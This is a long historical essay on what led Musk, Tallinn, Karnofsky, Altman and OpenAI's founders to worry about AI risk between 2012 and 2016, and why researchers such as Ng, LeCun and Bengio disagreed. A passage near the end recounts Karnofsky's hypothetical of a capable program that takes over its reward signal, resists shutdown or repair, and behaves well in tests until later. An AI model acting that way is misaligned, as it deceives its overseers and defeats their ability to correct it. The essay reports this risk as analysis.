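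Musk was relying on the researchers' judgement, and their letter listed fields that had made progress, but it did not name any program. If deep-learning results influenced his gift, they may have done so mostly through researchers who had followed them closely.

Two months later, Musk discussed AI at the Boao Forum in China with Robin Li, the head of Baidu, and Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft. Baidu had held the ImageNet record in January, and Microsoft had just announced that its program was better than a person. Musk mentioned neither result in the passages that Emerj quotes. He compared AI with nuclear energy, which is easy to release and hard to contain. He also expected AI to far surpass human intelligence soon after reaching it, much as Yudkowsky had argued against Hanson.

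Musk came closest to a concrete example at Stanford that October, when he discussed self-driving cars, part of his own business. He suggested judging acceleration by whether predicted dates get closer or further away as the years pass. Suppose that in 2005 someone expects self-driving cars in 20 years. If progress goes as expected, the remaining wait in 2015 should be 10 years. If the person now expects them in 3, progress has been faster than expected. Musk said his own predictions for self-driving cars had moved closer in this way. This measure depends on the forecaster as well as the technology, so someone who becomes more optimistic will also see acceleration.

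| Date | Occasion | What Musk pointed to |
|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | CNBC | His investments in DeepMind and Vicarious |
| August 2014 | Twitter | Bostrom's book |
| October 2014 | Vanity Fair event | The speed of progress |
| October 2014 | MIT | The difficulty of control |
| November 2014 | Edge | DeepMind and the speed of progress |
| January 2015 | Gift | Agreement among researchers |
| March 2015 | Boao Forum | A comparison with nuclear energy |
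| September 2015 | CNN | The speed of progress |
| October 2015 | Stanford | Self-driving cars |

By the definitions used for Russell, these statements include several general-progress claims but no cited result. Emerj describes its list as incomplete and mostly gives extracts, so Musk may have named DQN or AlexNet in an interview it missed. But if one program had been his main reason for concern, he would probably have mentioned it in at least one of the list's dozen entries from before 2016.

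### Lunch at the rocket factory

The accounts of how Musk became worried all appeared years later. The most detailed is in *The control key*, an extract from Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk. Musk met Hassabis at a conference in 2012, and Hassabis then visited him at SpaceX. Over lunch, Musk said he wanted to send people to Mars so that human consciousness would survive a world war or an asteroid strike. Hassabis told him to add AI to his list of threats, because machines might become superintelligent and decide to get rid of people. Musk was silent for almost a minute. He then invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work.

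Metz and colleagues tell nearly the same story as Isaacson, except that in their version Hassabis says Mars will work as long as superintelligent machines don't follow people there. They also report that Musk broke his informal rule against investing in companies he didn't run. The two accounts probably aren't independent, since only two people were in the conversation and Isaacson quotes one of them.

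Some of Musk's remarks from 2014 fit the story, though. On CNBC that June, when a presenter suggested escaping to Mars, he said that "the A.I. will chase us there pretty quickly". In October he told the Vanity Fair audience that an AI apocalypse might well follow people from Earth. These remarks are only modest support for the story, because an interviewer had brought up escape both times and the idea isn't hard to think of. But he was making Hassabis's point within two years of the lunch, long before either account of it appeared.

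If the story is right, Musk's concern began with an argument rather than a new result. DeepMind didn't describe DQN until December 2013, after the lunch. AlexNet won its contest in the autumn of 2012, so the lunch may have come before or after it, but neither account says they discussed AlexNet. Hassabis didn't need a new result to make his point. Metz and colleagues report that all three of DeepMind's founders had a connection to Yudkowsky, who had been making similar arguments for a decade.

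The investment may have strengthened his concern. Scarola reports in *Elon Musk Invested in an A.I. Company* that Musk told Vanity Fair in 2017 that it had given him "more visibility into the rate at which things were improving". In the Edge comment, he also treated access to DeepMind as the way to find out how fast AI was progressing. DeepMind was working on Atari games while he was an investor, so he could have heard about DQN before the public did. He may well have had it in mind when he talked about speed, but he didn't say so.

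### The Breakout video on the plane

One story does connect Musk with a particular result. In *Genius Makers* (2021), the New York Times journalist Cade Metz writes that Musk and the investor Luke Nosek watched DeepMind's Breakout video on a plane with Google's co-founder Larry Page on board. The story is mainly about how Page became interested in DeepMind.

Other accounts of Page's interest don't mention the plane. When Metz returned to the subject with colleagues in 2023, they wrote only that Page saw a demonstration of the program playing Atari games and "wanted in". Isaacson writes that Musk described DeepMind to Page within weeks of the 2012 lunch. Sebastian Mallaby writes in *The Infinity Machine*, his 2026 biography of Hassabis, that Musk bragged to Page about his stake in DeepMind. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about the biography, says this may have been an important reason Google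 bought the company, and *Book Review*, in the newsletter Millicosm, credits it with bringing DeepMind to Google's attention. Neither review mentions a video.

These versions are compatible, because Musk could have told Page about DeepMind in 2012, boasted about it several times and later watched the video with him. But they make the plane story weak evidence of what frightened Musk. Even if every detail is correct, the story would show that he had seen DQN play, but not that it changed his mind. He had already invested in DeepMind because of the danger.

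Page saw the same program and wanted to buy DeepMind. The people around the company agreed that its work was impressive, but whether they also found it alarming depended on what they already believed about superintelligence.

### The argument with Larry Page

Musk and Page had been friends for more than a decade, and Musk often stayed at Page's house. According to Isaacson, Musk kept raising the dangers of AI when they talked late at night, and Page dismissed them. Their most famous argument about it took place at a birthday party for Musk in the Napa Valley. Musk said that AI might make people irrelevant or extinct. Page asked why that would matter, since machines that surpassed people would just be the next stage of evolution. He called Musk a "specist", someone biased in favour of his own species, and Musk replied that he was indeed pro-human.

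Isaacson dates the party to 2013. Metz and colleagues date it to July 2015, when Musk turned 44, and say that some of the thirty or so guests gathered to hear a conversation beside a fire pit. The evidence for 2015 is stronger. Two people who attended the 2015 party were among the New York Times's sources, Rivlin (2025) also dates a bitter argument between the two men to that summer, and Musk later gave the same year in court. But the two men argued about AI more than once, so Isaacson may have combined an earlier quarrel with a later one.

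The date of the argument limits what it could have influenced. If it happened in 2013, it came before all of Musk's known public warnings and shortly before he tried to stop Google from buying DeepMind. He told Hassabis that the future of AI "should not be controlled by Larry", according to Business Insider's report on Isaacson's book, and he and Nosek tried to raise the money to buy the company themselves. Their offer never reached DeepMind's board. If the argument happened in 2015, it came a year after Musk called AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons, too late to have caused his concern but still early enough to influence the founding of OpenAI that December.

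Musk and Page mostly agreed about what AI would be able to do. Scarola quotes Page as saying in 2014 that people should presume machines would someday "reason, think and do things better than we can". They disagreed about whether it would be bad for such machines to replace people. Page thought consciousness would be just as valuable in a machine as in a human being. Even if he was right, the machines that replaced people might not be conscious or do anything worthwhile. Bostrom's paperclip machine could win a competition for resources and leave nothing of value behind. Scores on ImageNet or Breakout could not have settled this disagreement.

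Some of Musk's hostility was also personal. After DeepMind chose Google, he denounced Hassabis as an evil genius because Hassabis had once worked on a computer game called *Evil Genius*. Mallaby writes, in a passage quoted in the LessWrong review, that Musk was still bitter about the rejected bid a year later, but Musk hosted the first meeting of DeepMind's ethics board at SpaceX in August 2015. Accounts differ on what ended his friendship with Page. Metz and colleagues write that the two stopped speaking soon after the party, while according to Fortune (2023) the real break came when Musk hired Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's builders, away from Google for OpenAI.

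### What Musk told the court in 2026

In 2024 Musk sued OpenAI, accusing it of betraying its original mission as a non-profit. On 28 April 2026 he told the jury in Oakland, California, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist,'" according to Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. He said his concerns about AI had crystallised in that conversation, which he dated to 2015.

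Musk had a lot to gain from this version. He was seeking more than $150 billion in damages from OpenAI and Microsoft, and his case was stronger if he had founded OpenAI to protect humanity rather than to compete with Google. He also owned xAI, a for-profit rival of OpenAI. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* reports that OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, suggested that Musk worried most about safety when somebody else was in control. Musk also testified that he had met President Obama in 2015 to warn him about AI, and Savitt asked whether anyone else had ever said the meeting was about AI safety.

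Isaacson and the New York Times had both described the quarrel before Musk sued, so he didn't invent it for the trial. It may have pushed him to start a rival to Google. But the claim that his concerns crystallised in 2015 is hard to reconcile with his statements in 2014, when he was already recommending Bostrom, asking for regulation and predicting serious danger within ten years.

*Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reported that in May the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge dismissed the case. The jury therefore didn't have to decide which version was true.

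## What did the early funders and OpenAI's founders cite?

Musk was the best-known funder of work on AI risk in 2015, but Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn had started funding it years earlier, before AlexNet. The foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, joined them in 2015. Its head, Holden Karnofsky, had publicly argued against funding the Singularity Institute in 2012. He later attributed his change of view mostly to how people responded to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Deep-learning results mattered more to his estimate of how soon very powerful AI might arrive, and OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman also used them to estimate this.

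### Donors who started before AlexNet

Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists Thiel and Tallinn as key funders of the field between 2000 and 2012. Tallinn explained his reasons in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), the edited record of a phone call and emails that began in May 2011, about seventeen months before AlexNet's win. Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was trying to decide whether the Singularity Institute deserved donations.

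Tallinn said that the institute was the first group to bring the problem to his attention. He put the probability of people dying in an AI disaster "in double digits" and compared the situation to having a terminal disease. As evidence, he cited how people had transformed the planet over the past 100,000 years and wiped out many other species as a side effect. He found it hard to imagine that anyone could build systems as far above people as people are above insects without changing the world completely. He also thought that a sudden leap to such systems would be irreversible, so nobody could correct a mistake.

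This argument doesn't depend on what any program could do in 2011. Tallinn expected the important advances to come from neuroscientists and specialised start-ups rather than the big internet companies, with the possible exception of Google. Dario Amodei, a young scientist who joined the call and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, suggested that Google or Facebook might have insights within a few years that changed people's whole view of intelligent systems. He saw this as a reason to doubt that the institute's work would prove relevant.

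Thiel's reasons are harder to establish. He was already a donor before the results of 2012 to 2015, so they can't explain why he started. They could have made him more worried, and he did pledge money to OpenAI in December 2015. But according to Timelines Wiki, 2015 seems to have been the last year he gave to the field. He may have had other reasons to stop, but a donor alarmed by the results would more likely have continued.

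### Tools and agents

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, set out his objections five months before AlexNet's win. He thought that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps is a tool. It compares possible routes, scores them and shows the best one to the driver, who can ignore it. An agent would do the same calculation and then drive the car:

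tool: score every possible action → show the best one

agent: score every possible action → carry out the best one

Karnofsky argued that a program has no reason to trick anyone if it only displays its results, and that people could run nearly all existing software this way. His other examples were Google Search, Siri, Watson and the chess program Rybka. He therefore expected very advanced AI to arrive as a tool, which could then help people work out how to make a safe agent.

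Tallinn had already answered this in his emails, where he pointed out that a trivial extra program could turn a powerful tool into an agent. Suppose the tool predicts the results of any action but has no goal of its own. If someone connects it to a program that repeatedly queries it for messages to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, the combined system has that goal.

Karnofsky had also argued in the exchange that people wrote most superhuman programs themselves, and that hardly any program had taught itself from the rules, a goal and a simulated world. Two and a half years later, DQN learned Atari games without even being given the rules. This doesn't refute him, because he had accepted that trial and error could work for a specialised program in a simulated environment. He doubted that it could produce general intelligence, since the program would need a nearly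 perfect simulation of the real world to practise in.

DQN also shows why the distinction between tools and agents is less reassuring than it looks. An engineer could easily turn DQN into a tool by having it display its score for each joystick move instead of making the highest-scoring move. But the scores come out of about 1.7 million weights, without reasons a person could check, whereas Karnofsky had expected a tool to let its users see how it reached its conclusions.

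### What changed Karnofsky's mind

Karnofsky described the change in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, which he summarised in September 2016 in *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016). In 2012 he had assumed that any important subject has experts. Hardly any AI researchers endorsed the Singularity Institute's arguments, so he inferred that they knew of strong objections and weren't bothering to state them.

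He began to doubt this after moving to San Francisco in 2013, where he met more people who worked on machine learning. Their colleagues seemed uninterested in AI risk, or afraid of looking unserious, but did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing it.

By then Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, another young researcher, were regularly discussing AI with him. Both questioned MIRI's approach at a meeting with Yudkowsky that October, transcribed in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). Amodei imagined that Google might build a vision system about as capable as the human visual cortex within 10 or 20 years. He asked whether Yudkowsky would be comfortable using it as one part of a safe AI, even if it were as hard to understand as a neural network. Yudkowsky was "basically happy" to do so if the learning algorithm itself was well understood. He said he would be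 much more worried about existing algorithms if someone ran them on a computer the size of the moon. So a year after AlexNet, even Yudkowsky did not think that existing learning programs were dangerous.

GiveWell began a short investigation of AI risk in January 2014. In February it interviewed Tom Mitchell, a member of the 2009 AAAI panel, and then Russell. In April it interviewed the machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich. In June Karnofsky wrote that his best guess was that researchers had neglected the problem without good reason to be confident that it could wait.

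Karnofsky had skimmed *Superintelligence* before it came out and thought its message very similar to MIRI's, though clearer and more careful. He would have predicted that AI researchers would ignore it or attack it. Instead, public figures praised it, Russell agreed that value alignment was a real problem, and the criticisms Karnofsky read did not persuade him. He called this his "most dramatic update" on what experts thought. Another large update came from the January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, which led to the open letter. Reports from the conference convinced him that the strong hidden objections did not exist. He didn't treat the letter as a clear endorsement of Bostrom, because its wording was so broad.

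Open Philanthropy lists deep learning among several less important factors. Karnofsky said that learning more about the field's methods and seeing the excitement around them led him to think that reinforcement learning might make agents easier to build than tools, and that people might find it very hard to see how such programs reach their decisions. Both points undermined his 2012 objection. He did not name any particular program as an influence.

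Karnofsky's account is retrospective, but it is more believable than most because he had used deep-learning results in a public argument four months earlier and had no obvious reason to play them down. Most of what he said had changed his mind was evidence about researchers, which is only indirect evidence about AI. Experts may fail to produce a good objection because there isn't one, or because they have hardly thought about the subject. Karnofsky concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise.

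### The 2015 report and the first grants

GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (August 2015) reports that, according to many machine-learning researchers, there had been "substantial progress in machine learning in recent years". Its footnote cites the passage in the January open letter that lists six fields and no programs. For timelines, GiveWell relied on surveys in which many researchers saw a substantial chance that machines would be able to do most human jobs within 10 to 40 years. GiveWell said it knew of no single good source on recent progress and had learned about it mainly by talking to researchers.

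GiveWell was unsure whether the people who signed the letter thought that losing control of AI was worth researching. If they did, GiveWell saw that as a reason to take the problem more seriously. If they had signed without engaging with the question, GiveWell saw that as a reason for concern too, because people well placed to examine the risk were failing to do so. The concern would have been weaker if researchers had examined the problem and explained publicly why it didn't need work. GiveWell had looked for such explanations and found them largely unconvincing.

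By August, Open Philanthropy had already given $1,186,000 to a grant programme run by the Future of Life Institute. Musk had given the institute $10 million, and it planned to spend about $6 million of that in a first round. About 300 teams applied, asking for nearly $100 million, and Open Philanthropy decided that good proposals would go unfunded without more money. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) announced on 1 July that the programme had awarded nearly $7 million, including about £1 million for a joint Oxford and Cambridge research centre.

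The money went to 37 projects. Three were about learning what people want by watching what they do, the approach Russell had proposed. Others covered explanations of a program's decisions, control of autonomous weapons, AI's effects on the economy and MIRI's work on superintelligent systems.

Open Philanthropy mentioned no deep-learning result when it explained the grant. It wrote that machines could plausibly match people at a wide range of mental tasks "sometime this century". Deep learning was also somewhat under-represented among the winning projects, so the researchers behind the recent progress got relatively little of the first AI safety funding. Some strong proposals from leading institutions had been withdrawn, perhaps because the institute advised finalists that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed.

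These were small sums even for academic research. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reports that many three-year projects had budgets averaging around $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would expect one graduate student to cost. About eight of the 37 projects had been below the cut-off before Open Philanthropy added its money. Amodei, who sat on the review panel, had helped ten proposals through the first round, and four of them won grants.

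### The argument of May 2016

The foundation cited deep-learning results most fully on 6 May 2016, when Karnofsky explained why AI would be a major priority that year. He was interested in "transformative AI", meaning AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term is broader than superintelligence, because a system that greatly sped up science would count even if it lacked many human abilities.

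His colleague Daniel Dewey compiled a list of recent progress:

| Field | Results listed | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|
| Images | ImageNet error down from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015 | 5.1% for a trained person |
| Speech | Switchboard error down from about 24% to 16% in 2011, and to 8% by 2015 | Deep Speech 2 better on three of four other tests |
| Go | AlphaGo's wins in October 2015 and March 2016 | Beat a top player in four games out of five |
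| Atari | One system for many games, without tuning for each | "Human-like" on many games |
| Language and captions | Sequence-to-sequence models, attention and related methods | Usually worse than people |

Dewey chose the examples by how much they had impressed academic AI researchers, in the judgement of three technical advisers: Amodei, Steinhardt and Chris Olah. He left out self-driving cars and Watson's *Jeopardy!* win because they hadn't met that standard, though they might seem important to outsiders. Russell, Hawking and their co-authors had given both among their main examples in 2014, and Musk had pointed to self-driving cars in 2015.

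The argument from this list to a forecast runs roughly as follows:

1. One general method, deep learning, has recently worked on many different tasks.
2. A few general methods may therefore be enough for most intellectual work.
3. The known unsolved problems are not clearly numerous, and none clearly needs decades of work.
4. Expert surveys and estimates of the brain's computing power are consistent with this.
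5. The chance of transformative AI within 20 years is therefore at least 10 per cent.

### How strong is each step?

The first step of the argument is sound, although the 5.1 per cent, one of its best-known numbers, is Karpathy's own score and therefore weak evidence about people in general. The argument depends only on deep learning being widely useful, not on its being superhuman. The best evidence of wide usefulness comes from the Atari program, translation and captioning, which is also where the programs compared worst with people. A list of successes also can't show how often the method failed, and a fuller account would include DQN's score of zero on Montezuma's Revenge.

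Karnofsky treated the second step as an open question. Some people he spoke to thought each human ability needs its own algorithm, and others thought the brain reuses a few algorithms. He judged that the evidence from neuroscience and AI was compatible with both views, and that recent progress somewhat favoured the second. He saw a "live possibility" that deep learning plus one to three breakthroughs of similar importance would be enough. The successes so far had come on tasks with plenty of examples or a simulator to practise in, so it is risky to assume similar success at running a laboratory or a company.

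The third step depends almost entirely on the advisers. They and three other early-career researchers had drawn up a list of the main kinds of reasoning that AI could not yet reproduce. They had not published it, so outsiders couldn't check it. Karnofsky admitted that the group might have missed many problems. He compared AI with growing meat from stem cells, for which he could name several slow and difficult steps. The comparison partly weakens his argument. People can list the obstacles to growing meat because they understand the task fairly well, and nobody understood general intelligence that well.

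Karnofsky was open about how much he relied on these three people. They were friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and they were not a representative sample of researchers. Amodei had also co-written Deep Speech 2, which is on the list. On the other hand, all three did current research in machine learning, and few people with that knowledge were willing to spend months on such a speculative question. In a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky acknowledged the risk of an "echo chamber". By then the foundation had sought out 35 other researchers, particularly likely critics, and talked to 25. It met fewer strong sceptics than it expected, but a few prominent researchers who might have been sceptical declined to talk.

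The surveys in the fourth step add little. In the one Karnofsky considered most useful, the median answer gave a 10 per cent chance of machines that could do most human jobs by 2024, and the mean answer gave the same chance by 2034. Both dates fall within his 20 years. But he thought most people had answered without much thought, and he gave the surveys much less weight than his advisers' discussions.

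The last step, from a possibility to a number, is the weakest. Karnofsky wrote that he could find no solid justification for going below 10 per cent. It doesn't follow that 10 per cent is justified. Suppose the forecast is the product of three chances: that a few general methods are enough, that researchers find the missing ones within 20 years, and that the resulting systems are cheap and reliable enough to transform the economy. These two sets of guesses, which are not Karnofsky's, both look reasonable:

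0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 10 per cent

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 3.6 per cent

The list of results doesn't show which set is closer to the truth. Karnofsky partly allowed for this. He called the 10 per cent figure only moderately robust, and was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 1 per cent or more, a threshold both sets meet.

### Did the results come before the decision?

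The May 2016 post is imperfect evidence of why Open Philanthropy started working on AI. Karnofsky published it two months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, and its list includes that match. He called it debatable whether AlphaGo's success should have surprised anyone, so he doesn't seem to have relied heavily on the match. But a list compiled in 2016 can easily include reasons that the foundation did not have in 2014.

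Deep learning seems to have affected the size of the foundation's commitment more than the decision to make one. Karnofsky's views on expert opinion shifted during 2014 and in January 2015. The foundation named AI as a priority in March 2015 and committed at least $1 million to the grants around May. Karnofsky wrote that he changed his mind about how soon transformative AI might come "over the course of 2015". He also wrote that without the 10 per cent estimate, AI would probably still have been one of the foundation's causes, but with a lower priority.

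In the companion post, Karnofsky used DeepMind's Atari player, much as Russell had, to explain how a far more capable program might take control of its own reward signal. He added that such a program might stop people from switching it off or repairing it. It could behave well in every test beforehand, he said, if it found this strategy only after learning a lot about the real world. He said these risks did not apply to the AI systems of the day.

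### Altman's blog posts

Altman ran Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, when he published a two-part essay on machine intelligence in early 2015. Soon afterwards, his *Technology predictions* listed confident forecasts that had failed, including Rutherford's remark that atomic power was moonshine. It ended with one he clearly expected to fail too: "Superhuman machine intelligence is prima facie ridiculous."

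In the first part of the essay, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence, his term for roughly what Bostrom means by superintelligence, is probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He recommended Bostrom's book and repeated its argument that most goals give a machine reasons to seek resources. He added that he had learned as a student in Stanford's AI laboratory that programs often achieve their goals in ways nobody predicted.

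None of this depends on deep learning. Altman mentioned chess, *Jeopardy!* and self-driving cars, but only to complain that people stop counting an ability as intelligence once a program has it. He also conceded that there had been little progress in the past 40 years on the parts of intelligence that seemed really hard, such as learning and creativity.

A footnote to the second part is hard to reconcile with that concession. In it, Altman wrote that neural networks and reinforcement learning had both done better than he expected. He cited programs that caption photographs of complex scenes and software that beats people at video games using only the screen and the controls. He didn't name DQN, but no other well-known program of the time fits the description. He wrote that he was "always surprised how unimpressed most people seem" with these results.

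Among the funders and founders, Altman gives the clearest example of citing deep-learning results in a warning about AI. He did so at about the time Russell discussed DQN with Quanta. Altman made the game-playing system sound slightly better than it was by saying that it had never seen the games before, without mentioning that it had practiced them at length.

The footnote is about timing. Altman suggested that anyone who wanted to guess the date should think about computing power and algorithms. For computing power, he assumed 100 trillion connections in a human brain and neurons that fire five times a second on average:

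100 trillion × 5 = 500 trillion signals per second

Each of the graphics cards that Krizhevsky used for AlexNet could do about 1.6 trillion calculations a second. If one calculation could stand in for one signal in the brain, about 300 cards would match a brain. The real number is probably much higher, but someone who made such estimates would watch the algorithms closely, because if hardware was nearly good enough, a surprising new learning method could make human-level AI arrive much sooner.

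Altman thought superhuman machine intelligence was probably decades away, but he wanted governments to regulate its development. He wanted regular checks on what companies' systems could do and a requirement that people approve each step of any self-improving program.

### OpenAI's founding statement

Greg Brockman, who had been chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, became OpenAI's first full-time organiser. He had wanted to work on AI since reading Alan Turing after leaving school, but he first needed to be sure the new methods worked. In *My path to OpenAI*, which he wrote about a year after leaving Stripe, he said he was persuaded by accurate image classification, good speech recognition and surprisingly realistic generated images. He convinced a doubtful friend by turning off his phone's connection and showing that Google's translation app could still translate the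 text in front of its camera.

Brockman gave these as reasons to think AI was about to matter. He did not describe any of the results as frightening. He wanted to help bring about safe human-level AI, which he thought would be enormously beneficial. In the summer of 2015, Altman invited him to a dinner in Menlo Park with Musk, Ilya Sutskever, Amodei, Olah and a few others. They discussed how far away human-level AI was and what sort of organisation could best ensure that it was beneficial.

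OpenAI (2015) announced its founding on 11 December, with Altman and Musk as co-chairs and Sutskever as research director. Its founding statement says deep learning had achieved outstanding results in object recognition, machine translation and speech recognition, but does not mention Atari games. Because it cites fields rather than specific results, this is a general claim of progress like the one in the January open letter, except that OpenAI credits deep learning by name. The statement contrasts deep learning with chess programs, whose methods had turned out to be much less general than people had hoped.

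Several of OpenAI's founders had produced the results themselves. Sutskever had helped build AlexNet and Google's translation networks, Karpathy had worked on captioning, and Wojciech Zaremba had helped discover adversarial examples. They cited this progress partly to recruit colleagues to an ambitious new laboratory.

The statement contains little about danger. It says it is hard to imagine how much human-level AI could benefit society, or how much it could "damage society if built or used incorrectly". The original wording was slightly more cautious than the version now on OpenAI's website. In the copy that appeared the same day in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), OpenAI wanted AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely", but the current page omits the word "safely".

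OpenAI's backers, including Musk, Altman, Brockman and Thiel, committed $1 billion, more than 140 times that summer's grants for safety research. OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. The donors had different histories, and a joint announcement can't show what persuaded each of them.

Altman, Brockman and Karnofsky named many of the same results, but not independently. Altman thanked Karnofsky and especially Amodei for reading drafts of his essay. Brockman learned about deep learning with help from Amodei and Olah, and Karnofsky relied on both of them for his forecast. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems of how people outside this small group saw deep learning in 2015.

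## Why did most of the researchers behind these results not share the concern?

Most of the researchers behind these results did not think that AI threatened humanity. In 2015 Andrew Ng of Baidu, Yann LeCun of Facebook and Yoshua Bengio of Montreal all thought that existing programs lacked abilities that nobody knew how to give them, so human-level AI was a long way off. Ng and LeCun also thought that a dangerous machine would need something like human malice. Geoffrey Hinton doubted that people could control a machine smarter than themselves, but he did not expect one before 2070.

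The researchers behind these results knew them best, and most were not alarmed, which suggests that the results were not alarming in themselves. The main exception was DeepMind, but one of its founders had written about the dangers of superintelligence before the company existed.

### The Montreal laboratory

David Krueger was one of the few people the results did frighten. In late 2012 he took Hinton's online course on neural networks, where he learned about AlexNet and saw a network write text one character at a time. The text was mostly incoherent, but the network made up plausible new words. Krueger had assumed that AI as capable as people was at least a century away, and he says his estimate fell to a couple of decades in an afternoon. He had been thinking about AI since 2007, when a fellow student told him it would be the most important event in human history, so the results changed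 when he expected such AI to arrive more than how much he thought was at stake.

In 2013 Krueger began a master's degree in Bengio's laboratory, which would soon publish its work on translation and attention. He expected to find that the experts had good reasons not to worry, looked forward to AI replacing people, or hadn't thought about it. He found that mostly they hadn't thought about it. When a colleague asked over drinks what would happen after superhuman AI, Krueger said it would "eat the earth", and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy.

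The argument only got going after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out. Krueger remembers Bengio saying that people worried because they read too much science fiction, and that whales have bigger brains than humans without being superintelligent. That is true, but Bostrom never claimed that brain size was enough. In early 2015 Bengio sent the group a radio interview in which he had played down the danger. A thread of 66 emails followed, 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio.

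Krueger wrote this account about ten years later, after arguing with colleagues about AI risk throughout those years, and he may remember their arguments as worse than they were. But he also reprints his email from the time, in which he wrote that he agreed more with "the alarmists" than with his supervisor.

### Good at one thing

The sceptics' most common argument was that every successful program did only one kind of task. In a February 2016 post, LeCun pointed out that a $30 toy could beat most people at chess and that programs could recognise obscure breeds of dog, but nobody knew how to build a machine with general intelligence (reprinted in Muehlhauser 2016, *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*). A year earlier, Ng had said he saw no "realistic path" from the software he worked on to anything dangerous, according to Splinter's *The case against killer robots*.

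DeepMind accepted much of this. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), a profile of Bostrom, describes a meeting at the Royal Society where Hassabis acknowledged that his company's system failed at tasks that needed long-range planning, knowledge of the world or waiting for a reward.

Tom Mitchell, who had sat on the 2009 AAAI panel, told the magazine that how far AI had to go depended on how the brain works. If the brain uses a million separate tricks, such as one for smell and one for faces, AI has hardly started, but if it uses something like 23 general mechanisms working together, AI may be much closer. Computer vision had turned out not to need a million tricks. Mitchell said he no longer felt there were "gaping holes", as he had 25 years earlier, but added that nobody had a good way to put the pieces together.

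Experts also found it hard to judge how soon machines would gain new abilities. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, who studies vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said that getting a machine to describe an image would take another cycle of basic research, lasting 20 years or more. A month later Google announced a program that captioned images. Poggio told The New Yorker that the program merely associated objects with words and didn't understand what it saw. His criticism was reasonable, since the program mostly reused stock captions, but it could already do a rough version of what he had expected to take decades.

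### Learning without labels

Ng had a more technical reason for thinking that human-level AI needed new ideas. He told Splinter that English-to-Chinese translation programs had trained on nearly all the parallel text in the world, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He reasoned that people must therefore learn in a very different way. He was still making this case in early 2016, when he wrote in *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?* that almost all the value of deep learning came from supervised learning.

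LeCun said much the same to IEEE Spectrum in early 2015. Researchers had working methods for unsupervised learning, in which a program finds patterns in unlabelled data, but they could get better results by collecting more labelled data. The brain is far better at unsupervised learning than machines are, so he thought they were missing some very basic principles.

Some rough arithmetic shows why labels alone can't explain how people learn. AlexNet had 60 million weights and 1.2 million labelled photographs, or one label for every 50 weights. The brain has something like 100 trillion connections, and a ten-year-old has lived for about 315 million seconds:

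labels needed at AlexNet's ratio: 100 trillion ÷ 50 = 2 trillion

labels per second: 2 trillion ÷ 315 million ≈ 6,300

Parents name far fewer than 6,300 things a second. A connection in the brain isn't the same as a weight in AlexNet, but the gap is so large that a rough comparison is enough.

Russell told The New Yorker that AI would need more breakthroughs, but that they can happen overnight and companies were spending billions of dollars to get them. DQN was a partial exception to the need for labels, since it learned from a score, though few tasks outside games supply a score after every move.

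The sceptics were right that the reliance on labelled data was an important limitation, but it was easier to overcome than most of them expected. A language model learns by predicting the next word of ordinary text, so the text supplies the answers and nobody has to label it. Google's 2015 chatbot already learned from film subtitles in roughly this way. LeCun had told IEEE Spectrum that the reliance on supervised learning would not last.

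### Overpopulation on Mars

In his best-known remark, Ng said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He told Splinter that evil AI might come in hundreds or thousands of years, but that it was too far away for him to know how to "productively work on that". At a symposium that December, he compared the worry to planning for the difficulties of travel to Alpha Centauri (Conn 2015, *The AI Wars*). The Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum told The New Yorker that AI was "eons away".

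On Edge, Russell replied to people who expected no risk for centuries with the story of Rutherford and Szilard. But one could tell as many stories about technologies that experts expected soon and that still haven't arrived.

Karnofsky looked for a systematic argument behind Ng's claim that advanced AI was hundreds of years away, but found none. He thought Ng could be right about some kinds of advanced AI. In the survey he considered most useful, the average answer gave a 90 per cent chance that machines would be able to do most jobs within 200 years. He didn't trust the survey much, but it showed that Ng wasn't speaking for the whole field.

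Russell later criticized the Mars comparison. In IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, he asks whether people who spotted an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069 would wait until 2068 to act. The right time to start depends on how long the solution takes as well as on when the danger arrives. If making AI safe takes 20 years of research, and there is at least a 10 per cent chance of very powerful AI within 20 years, as Karnofsky estimated, then putting off the research means accepting at least a 10 per cent chance of finishing too late.

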